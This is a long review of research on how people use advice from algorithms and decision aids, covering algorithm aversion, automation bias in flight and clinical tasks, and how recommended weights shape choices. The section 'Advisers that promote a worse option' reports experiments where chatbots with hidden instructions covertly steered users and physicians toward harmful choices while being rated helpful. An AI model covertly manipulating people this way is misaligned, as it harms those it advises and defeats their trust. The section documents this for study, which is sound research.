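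Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm label to reduce the weight by 0.14, but the label had increased it.

Because a label can carry information about accuracy, it was reasonable for anyone in the last experiment in the table to guess that an algorithm would do better than one unknown participant. The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary people, so the results do not show that anyone would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or an experienced forecaster.

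People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one person drawn at random from a pool of 314 or from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. Advice from one random person should get a weight of about 0.5, while the algorithm's should get nearly 1, because the average of 314 guesses is much more accurate than a single guess. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they showed algorithm appreciation but underrelied on the algorithm far more than on the person.

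Logg and colleagues then used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues to test whether people would choose an algorithm's estimate over their own. They asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would decide their bonus, before anyone had made an estimate or seen the facts about the state. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The two groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's.

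### Can aversion and appreciation both be right?

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles do. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Their own participants decided how far to follow the adviser without knowing how accurate it was. The same person could therefore favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing its mistakes.

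*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. This preference weakened when they saw how the investments were doing along the way.

People do not always react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's. In Zhang's experiment, students learned the right answer after every question, and some thought their adviser was a chatbot while others thought it was a human expert. For each extra 10 percentage points of apparent accuracy, students gave the advice about 0.06 more weight if they thought it came from a chatbot and 0.05 more if they thought it came from an expert. This difference was well within the margin of error, although the label did affect how students reacted to the most recent answer. Overall, the label made no significant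 difference to how much weight they gave the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see an algorithm err, so there is good evidence that this experience makes people rely on it less. It is less certain that people judge a machine more harshly than a person with the same record.

The type of task does little to explain the disagreement between the two papers. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even in predictions of romantic attraction, which seems an unlikely subject for an algorithm. However, their participants were predicting someone else's taste. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rely more on friends than on recommender systems when they want books, films or jokes for themselves. This may be good judgment, because a friend may know what they like.

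The evidence on expertise is weaker. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in American national security. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made forecasts about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

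The professionals' dismissal of all advice is egocentric discounting more than algorithm aversion. Expertise may not be the only cause, since the professionals were also older than the public and all but three were men. Ignoring the advice was not always a mistake. For example, the advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, but they were imposed two days before the deadline.

Logg and colleagues randomly assigned people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and either their own or someone else's, and the alternative changed the share choosing the algorithm by 22 percentage points. An experiment that offers only a choice between oneself and an algorithm therefore mixes egocentric discounting with algorithm aversion. This could make people look more averse to algorithms than they are, but it can't explain why seeing a model's errors made people less willing to use it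 even when the alternative was a stranger's estimate.

### The adviser people prefer and the advice they use

In 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them about as much. Musso and Kappes (2023) had earlier presented two experiments with the same design, probably two of the same three, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants said which adviser they would prefer, then received human or AI advice over 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game, with rewards based on their performance. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso describes the aim as finding out whether a preference for human advisers affects how people use the advice. It seems to have made little difference, so a survey of preferences would have wrongly predicted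 that people would resist the AI's advice.

A preference for human advisers can still keep people from trying AI advice they would have liked. When participants in one experiment in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* could choose their adviser, most chose the financial professional, even though people who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often and were more satisfied.

Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite preference, again with no matching difference in behaviour. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. There is no correct amount to donate, so the experiment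 cannot show whether anyone relied on the advice too little.

These comparisons concern the kind of adviser, but users also need to respond to how good the adviser is. In a University of Milano-Bicocca study, Zonca and colleagues tested this with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. One adviser resembled the participant. The others were more or less accurate than the participant, were overconfident or too cautious, or differed in how well their stated confidence indicated when they were right. Participants relied more on the better advisers, but their accuracy fell particularly far short of the best possible when they worked with them.

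Zonca and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to people giving too much weight to their own judgment and feeling of confidence, and failing to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to the decision in front of them. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to telling oneself too often that the adviser usually knows better, "but not in this particular case". That thought is sometimes correct, as with Meehl's professor and the broken leg, but participants acted on it more often than the evidence justified. The losses varied widely between people and depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Since every adviser was artificial, the study does not show whether people would have used a human's advice better.

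### What a forced first estimate leaves out

In the standard design, participants commit to a figure before they see the advice. Outside the laboratory, the aid's figure is often on the screen before the user has made an estimate. Anchoring would then pull users towards the aid's figure instead of their own, so the same person might underrely on advice in an experiment and overrely on it at work. The average weight of 39% does not measure how much people would rely on advice that came first.

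Participants in these experiments also have no way to check the advice, whereas a pharmacist who doubts a warning can look up the drugs. Participants cannot weigh the person in the photograph, and Logg and colleagues asked their song forecasters not to search the internet. These experiments therefore cannot detect automation bias, which can only be observed when people are able to check the advice.

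The quality of the advice also limits the findings. The model in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues was always the better choice, and the advice of 163 pounds in the photograph task was almost exactly right, so participants could go wrong by relying on the advice too little but hardly by relying on it too much. These experiments are good at revealing underreliance, but they cannot show how often people would follow seriously wrong advice.

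The design also removes most of the social side of taking advice. Participants dealt with their advisers through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues analysed, and met them face to face in only two. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people take advice from software than from other people, so they may understate how much weight people give to a trusted colleague.

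Finally, a person making an estimate can move part of the way towards the machine's figure, but many decisions don't allow such a compromise. A doctor who wants to wait when the aid recommends surgery has to choose between the two.

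## Experiments in which the machine recommends one option

In experiments where an aid recommends a single action, such as shutting down an engine, participants can often check other evidence on the screen. These experiments can therefore reveal automation bias.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students the same simulated flight task, half with a decision aid and half without. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight flights. The aid announced events and told students which button to press. The experimenters warned students who had the aid that it could fail, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate,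 so students could quickly check the aid against them.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, but this figure has no comparison group because the other students received no instructions. According to Skitka's report to NASA, only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

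According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others, but the totals in the NASA report are more mixed. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

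With the aid, students gave about six fewer correct responses when it failed and about eleven more when it worked. At these rates, they would have done worse with the aid than without it if it had failed on more than about one event in five. This assumes that they would have followed a less reliable aid just as readily, which they might not have. The totals count every event equally, but in a real cockpit, one missed engine fire could easily outweigh eleven routine button presses.

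Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

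### How a suggestion changes the search for evidence

The students' errors show that they did not act on the gauges, but not whether they looked at them. An experiment with 30 airline pilots recorded more of the process. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a study funded by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, asked pilots to reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

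- **Sketching:** pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, time and best altitudes.
- **On request:** pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The storms could easily have grown together, but the software treated the forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose this route, compared with three with the on-request version and four with the automatic version. This is the basis for the claim in the study's abstract that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of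 one against four or larger about 30% of the time, so the ratio is weak evidence on its own.

The records of what pilots examined are more informative. In the first case, six of the ten pilots with the sketching version worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other two groups. To draw a route north of the storm, they had to look closely at a fork where the shorter leg passed near the forecast storm. Six pilots chose a wider detour, and their comments showed they were allowing for error in the forecast. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's route on the national map, checked a few figures and accepted it. One with the automatic version concluded, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now." The computer's route was reasonable, so accepting it did no harm, but these pilots had not considered what would happen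 if the storm moved.

In the third case, pilots considered alternatives even when the computer suggested a route automatically. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five with the sketching version and three with the on-request version. Several pilots with the automatic version found the safer western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They returned to the computer's suggestion without considering the uncertainty about the storms on either side of it. One of them admitted afterwards that he preferred the western route.

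The pilots treated the suggestion as the default and examined the alternatives more strictly. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that calling the pilots "overreliant" explains very little. Counting the alternatives the pilots considered would not have revealed the problem either, since those with the automatic version considered the most.

Working without suggestions caused different mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose a southern detour that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the map of winds, so they did not realise they would face headwinds in the south. All ten pilots with the automatic version took the northern route, which the computer had suggested. In the third case, one pilot with the sketching version chose the dangerous eastern route without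 prompting, and another planned a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias. Aviation Today lists four that Skitka and her colleagues considered. People may take shortcuts to save effort, try less hard because they are sharing the work, feel less responsible for the result, or treat the computer as an authority. Other researchers have blamed divided attention, since people often have to monitor an aid while doing something else. Philosophers also debate the causes. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss a "cognitive heuristic account", in which following the aid is a mental shortcut, and an "overtrust account".

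Saving effort is a plausible motive for not checking, because most checks find nothing wrong. Only about one in 16 of the aid's instructions in the flight task was wrong. But the students expected, on average, that nearly one in five would be, which gave them good reason to check. They also didn't put the saved effort to use elsewhere. Students with the aid were no better than the others at following the target with the joystick, and they rated the experiment as equally difficult.

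Divided attention cannot fully explain the errors, because the students without the aid had the same joystick task and still missed only 3% of the critical events. It may matter in combination with an aid, because a busy person has to decide what to stop watching and might naturally choose the gauges that a computer also monitors. The experiment had no group with an aid and no joystick task, so it cannot show whether the errors would have disappeared if the students had been less busy.

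The students also did not believe that the aid was better than the gauges. All 40 who used the aid remembered correctly that the gauges were accurate, and 37 remembered that the aid was not completely reliable. They may still have trusted the aid more than their own reading of the gauges. Aviation Today suggests that, similarly, a pilot who has not been following events closely may suspect that he has missed something before he suspects that the computer is wrong.

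Skitka's NASA report distinguishes people who never look at the other evidence from people who notice it but discount it. A louder warning to check would do little for the second group, who have already looked. The flight planners complicate this distinction because many examined plenty of evidence but did not apply the same standard to every route.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, tried to separate the ways advice can affect a decision by fitting a mathematical model to people's choices and response times. Participants did a simulated air traffic control task in which they looked for aircraft on conflicting paths. In the model, evidence for each possible answer accumulates over time, and the person gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. Advice can change how the person processes the evidence on the screen, or it can count directly towards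 an answer whatever the screen shows.

Wrong advice can delay a correct answer or cause a wrong one, depending on how it affects the evidence a controller accumulates. In a simplified example, a controller needs 100 units of evidence to answer, and the radar picture supplies 10 units a second for "conflict", the right answer. Working alone, the controller answers correctly after 10 seconds. Now suppose an aid wrongly advises "no conflict". If the advice only makes the controller doubt the picture, so that evidence for "conflict" accumulates at 7 units a second, the controller still answers correctly but takes about 14 seconds. If the advice itself adds 12 units a second to "no conflict", that answer reaches 100 units first, after about 8 seconds, and the controller is wrong.

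Participants were more accurate with the aid than without it when its advice was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. When they resisted wrong advice, they took longer to reach the right answer than when working alone. They mostly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an adviser. When the aid was right 95% of the time, its advice also acted as a trigger. The trigger effect tended to be stronger in people who reported more trust in the aid.

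It is sensible to rely more on a more reliable aid, but each of its errors is then likely to do more damage. Of 100 recommendations, the less reliable aid would get 25 wrong and the more reliable one 5. An experiment that reports only what happened on the wrong recommendations would make the better aid look worse.

### When people rely on advice selectively

People do not always follow a machine's recommendation. To test whether they choose when to use it, experimenters can make an aid less accurate than people are on easy items and more accurate than they are on hard ones. *Is it auto or manual?*, a conference abstract, describes experiments in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 55% on hard ones, and an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both. The experimenters told participants how accurate the algorithm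 was.

If half the displays are easy, a person who always ignores this algorithm will get 75% right, one who always follows it will get 70%, and one who uses it only on hard displays will get 82.5%. In experiments of this kind, people mostly ignored the aid on easy items and relied on it on hard ones. More chances to learn about the algorithm made them rely on it more, but also test its recommendations more.

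In one experiment in *Is it auto or manual?*, participants had to ask for a recommendation if they wanted one, and they did not always judge well when to ask. When the algorithm was right 80% of the time instead of 70%, they asked for its advice more often on easy displays, although they were still much better at these than it was. In another experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after a delay. Response times suggested at least two kinds of user: those who quickly agreed with the algorithm and those who tried to combine its answer with what they saw.

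These results are compatible with Skitka's. A person can tell when a cloud of dots is hard to judge, and so knows when help would be useful. In the flight task, a false instruction looked like any other until the student checked the gauges. People may therefore be good at ignoring an aid on tasks they know they can do well, but poor at catching its unexpected failures. Users can appear careful or careless in an experiment, depending on whether they are given a sign of when the aid is likely to be wrong.

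Some people reject good recommendations even when they know how accurate the recommendations are. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task*, asked participants to judge from three grades whether students had graduated with honours. A simple rule gave the right answer 70% of the time. The experimenters told some participants that most people could not beat the rule and that those who tried did much worse. Most participants still did not always follow it, and they scored lower than if they had. Participants who learned after each case whether they had been right followed the rule less often than those who did not. Feedback may have encouraged them to look for patterns that were not there, since even the best available rule was wrong in 30% of cases.

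### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

The students in the flight task might have followed a human co-pilot just as readily. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested whether knowing that advice came from an AI was enough to cause overreliance. Participants made decisions under uncertainty for real rewards, and their choices also affected other people. Those who knew that an AI had generated the advice followed it even when it contradicted both the available evidence and their own assessment. This often led to worse results for them and sometimes for others who had no say in the decision.

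Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than equivalent advice from a human expert. This comparison may explain part of the difference between the papers, because participants could have overrelied on both advisers equally, which would not show up in the results.

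Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for *selective adherence*, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. An overall acceptance rate would not reveal this pattern. The 904 participants in the second experiment showed it, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The 1,345 civil servants in a third experiment did not. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert to bias.

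### Advisers that promote a worse option

In all the experiments described so far in this section, the aid made mistakes but did not try to persuade anyone. Chatbots can argue for a recommendation and answer objections, so several recent experiments have tested what happens when one has a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were one that might not exist, one over budget and one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

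The chatbots all used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. One had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often participants changed their preference.

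| | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The preprint's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, with 35.8% switching to a harmful option after talking to the neutral chatbot and 62.3% after talking to the one with a hidden aim, which would reduce the gap from 33 percentage points to about 27. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version, *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026),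 the chatbots with a hidden aim in that version raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems.

Most participants did not notice the chatbot's hidden aim. In the purchasing decisions, 86.8% of those who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Asking users whether an aid is helpful is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is serving them. Some participants became suspicious, especially when the chatbot also had a list of tactics. In that group, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

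Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm, because adding the list of tactics made little difference. But the experiment does not show what a hidden aim would do by itself, because even the chatbot without the list had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with it. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

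Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. Tastes and attitudes to risk could not justify choosing the worse fund, so the drop is stronger evidence of a mistake than a change in people's ratings of a fitness tracker.

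Expertise gave doctors little protection in an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, made decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases from their own field. Each used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% under the second. Their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

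With the harmful version of the model, 190 of the physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of these reported nothing unusual about the model. Only two physicians suspected systematic manipulation. More experienced doctors were not clearly safer. The difference of 47 percentage points compares the harmful version with the helpful one, not with doctors working alone, so it includes any benefit from the helpful version as well as the damage from the harmful one.

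Specialists can also defer when no option is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that 50 analysts went along with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time. But chatbots do not always change what people do. In Cheung's donation experiment, chatbots shared more facts than human advisers and gave their opinions and reasons more often, yet the amounts people donated did not change. Those chatbots had no hidden instructions to push people in one direction, and people may already have had firm views about giving.

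An adviser that is trying to mislead people is a much harder test than an aid that sometimes fails. It chooses its arguments to suit its aim, so its errors are not a random sample of those an ordinary aid would make. These experiments show how far an adviser can lead people when its interests conflict with theirs, but not how often people accept an honest adviser's mistakes.

### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing.

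Combining people with the AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the experiments on selective reliance, because people who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when the advice is wrong. The finding is less encouraging for buyers of decision aids, who usually choose one because it outperforms the people who will use it.

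Comparing the combined result with the better of the person alone and the machine alone is a demanding test. Both scores contain some random error, so picking the higher one after the experiment tends to make the standard slightly too high. Some experiments also leave almost nothing to gain from combining the two, as Guo and colleagues found with the fake hotel reviews. The average loss therefore does not mean that people used the advice badly in every experiment, but it does show that keeping a person in charge of the final choice does not guarantee a better decision than the machine would make alone.

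*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviews 74 studies from health care and other fields. Its meta-analysis of clinical systems found that wrong advice increases the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice, a figure that is often repeated. The increase is relative, so if doctors working alone would get 20 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise the number to about 25. The figure does not cover cases in which the system is right, which may be far more common.

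It also looks small compared with the results of Skitka and her colleagues, whose aided students missed about 14 times as many events as unaided students when the aid failed to announce them. Much of the difference arises because the unaided students missed almost nothing, so a moderate number of errors was a very large relative increase. Clinical cases are harder, and when doctors already get many of them wrong without help, their error rate cannot rise by as large a factor.

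Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, to test the common view that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. They also found it in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was difficult to check. A doctor with only one patient to think about may therefore still accept a wrong answer if verifying it would take a lot of work. The evidence for this is patchy, because the studies reported automation bias in very different ways. Few tested whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it.

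## Experiments on recommended weights and methods of choosing

An aid can determine a choice without naming an option by recommending how much weight to give each criterion. Suppose an employer has three finalists for a job and has scored each out of ten on a work test, an interview and references. To get a total, the employer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If the test has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, candidate A's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2.

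| Candidate | Test | Interview | References | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Candidate A comes first with one set of weights and last with the other. Candidate C wins if the interview has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, scoring 7.0 to B's 6.8 and A's 5.2. Whoever sets the weights can therefore make any of the three win without changing their scores on the criteria.

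A small change in the weights can change the recommendation. If the interview and references share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever the test counts for more than about 45%. Aids that suggest 50% and 40% for the test will therefore recommend different people, and few employers could say which weight is right.

### When exact weights matter

Robyn Dawes, who also worked on the 1986 experiment about students' honours, argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights often predict well. Dawes compared human judges with several formulas. One used the weights that best reproduced each judge's own predictions. Another gave every criterion the same weight. A third used weights fitted to past cases, and Dawes tested it on new ones. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect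 one.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula copying the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights twice. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, a problem equal weights avoid. Someone still has to choose sensible criteria, know whether a high score on each is good or bad, and put the scores on a common scale.

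Equal weights also do well because good qualities often go together. If three criteria are on the same scale and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, totals using weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a correlation of 0.96 with totals using equal weights. The two methods would rank a large pool of applicants in almost the same order. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.87 if the criteria are unrelated, and to 0.70 if each pair has a correlation of −0.3.

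The three finalists are an extreme case of the last kind. Each candidate's test and interview scores add up to 13, so a higher test score always comes with an equally lower interview score. With equal weights, the references alone decide the order. Shortlists tend to show this trade-off, since an applicant who is weak on one criterion only reaches the final round by being strong on another. Dawes's finding is therefore more reassuring for predictions across many cases than for an employer's choice among three finalists.

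### Weights people set themselves

The formula that copied the judges did better than the judges because it applied their weights the same way every time. People who set their own weights and stick to them might therefore keep much of a formula's advantage. They might also be more willing to use their own weights than a formula someone else prescribed.

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, who have studied this trade-off in hiring, call it the "autonomy-validity dilemma". Employers dislike rules that leave them nothing to decide, but tend to predict less accurately when they set the rules aside. Their *"Adding an egg" in algorithmic decision making* (2023) is named after the story that cake mixes sold better once the cook had to add an egg. It reports that giving people more autonomy over the algorithm made their predictions more accurate. Users and other people affected by the decisions also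 thought better of the procedure.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) also measured how often people chose to use an algorithm. Participants forecast how well students had done on a standardised test, and could choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Some had to take the model's forecasts as they were. Others could adjust them slightly. The results differ by outcome:

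- **Use:** in the second study, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and was still 68% when the limit was 2.
- **Accuracy:** participants who could modify the model made better forecasts, because more of them used it.
- **Satisfaction:** in the third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process. They were also more likely to think the model was better than they were, and to choose it again.

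People seem to want some control over a model's forecasts but to care little how much they get. Letting them adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles to its error, which is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5.

The same concession can do more harm when people adjust weights. Suppose an aid recommends a weight of 0.5 for the work test and 0.25 for each of the other two criteria, and lets the employer change the work test's weight by up to 0.05. At 0.5, A beats B by 6.75 to 6.50. At 0.45, with the remaining weight split equally, B wins by 6.55 to 6.53. A slight adjustment can therefore reverse a close decision. Whether the new decision is worse depends on whether the employer had a good reason for the adjustment.

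### The illusion of control

A decision aid can also make people more satisfied without making them more accurate. Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who planned production in a simulated business. Some had a "what-if" tool, which let them see the projected consequences of a decision before committing to it. The tool made people more confident in their performance but did not improve their results.

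Kottemann and colleagues explain this as an *illusion of control*, psychologist Ellen Langer's 1975 term for expecting more success than the odds justify. In one of Langer's experiments, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been assigned one wanted $1.96. Picking a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning, but making choices does help in games of skill. Trying out one plan after another on a computer may have a similar effect.

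This complicates the case for letting people set weights. An employer who moves a slider and watches the candidates' rankings change could feel thorough even if the final weights were no better than equal ones. In the forecasting studies, the feeling of control did some good because it led people to adopt a model that was more accurate than they were. The production planners had no such model to adopt. An employer's satisfaction with adjustable weights is therefore not evidence that the weights are good.

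### Changing the method instead of the answer

Some aids reduce the information people have to consider without changing the weights. In Walsh and Feigh's *Consideration of Strategy-Specific Adaptive Decision Support*, participants did a simulated disaster-relief task with 100 options and six attributes, such as flooding, power and population, for a total of 600 pieces of information. One aid cut the attributes to three and another cut the options to 50, so each left 300 pieces.

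Removing an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Dropping the references and weighting the other two criteria equally would leave the three job candidates tied at 6.5. The benefit of an aid that removes attributes therefore depends on which ones it removes.

Walsh and Feigh first observed 178 people working without help and classified them by how many attributes appeared to guide their choices. They then invited 90 back to work with one of the aids or with none. People with an aid became more accurate, finished faster and clicked less, while those without one did not improve. The aids mainly helped the weakest performers. Walsh and Feigh found no difference between aids that suited a person's usual way of choosing and aids that didn't. But dividing 90 people among three conditions and three styles left only about ten in each combination, so the study could easily have missed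 a modest benefit from matching.

Giving people a recommendation in a decision with several criteria has had less encouraging results. In Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert's *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (2025), 90 engineers took part in two experiments, choosing between pairs of jet engine brackets with suggestions from a simulated AI. They had to balance weight against strength in one experiment and also consider manufacturing time in the other.

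To decide which bracket was better, the researchers sorted 381 designs from a real competition into layers. The top layer held the designs that no other design could match on one objective without losing on another. The researchers then removed that layer and repeated the process until every design had a place. The AI's suggestion could be right (the bracket from the better layer), wrong (the one from the worse layer) or arbitrary (when the two were about equally good).

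When one bracket was better, the engineers followed suggestions less often than they should have, and often did worse as a result. When the brackets were about equal, they followed the arbitrary suggestion too often with two objectives but not with three. Showing an example to explain the suggestion had no detectable effect.

Some of this apparent underreliance may reflect a disagreement about weights. The layers rank designs without accounting for how much anyone values strength over lightness, and a top-layer bracket does not have to beat every lower one on both. For example, a very light but flexible bracket may be in the top layer because nothing else is as light, while a heavier, stiffer one is in a lower layer because a third design is slightly lighter and stiffer. If the choice is only between the first two, an engineer who cares mainly about stiffness has good reason to reject the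 suggested light one. The shortfall in reliance is clear evidence of error only where the suggested bracket was at least as good as the alternative on every objective.

### Advice that explores more or less than the person

When people choose repeatedly, they must also decide how much to value learning about unfamiliar options. They can *exploit* what they know, for example by returning to a favourite restaurant, or *explore* by trying a new one. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, using a "multi-armed bandit" task, named after the slot machine. Participants chose repeatedly among ten boxes that paid different average rewards, and earned a bonus based on their points.

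The algorithm that advised participants added a bonus for uncertainty to each box's estimated reward. In a simplified example, one box has an estimated reward of 60 and an uncertainty of 4, and another has 52 and 15. With an uncertainty weight of 0.2, the first box scores higher, at 60.8 to 55. With a weight of 1, the second scores higher, at 67 to 64. The algorithm can therefore give different advice from the same estimates, depending on how much it favours exploration.

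Everyone first played without advice, which let the researchers estimate each person's tendency to explore. They then assigned people to an algorithm that explored a lot, a moderate amount or a little, or to a control group with no advice. Among the 587 people analysed, all three kinds of advice improved choices, but people were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did. Similarity between the person and the algorithm did not make people more willing to follow its advice.

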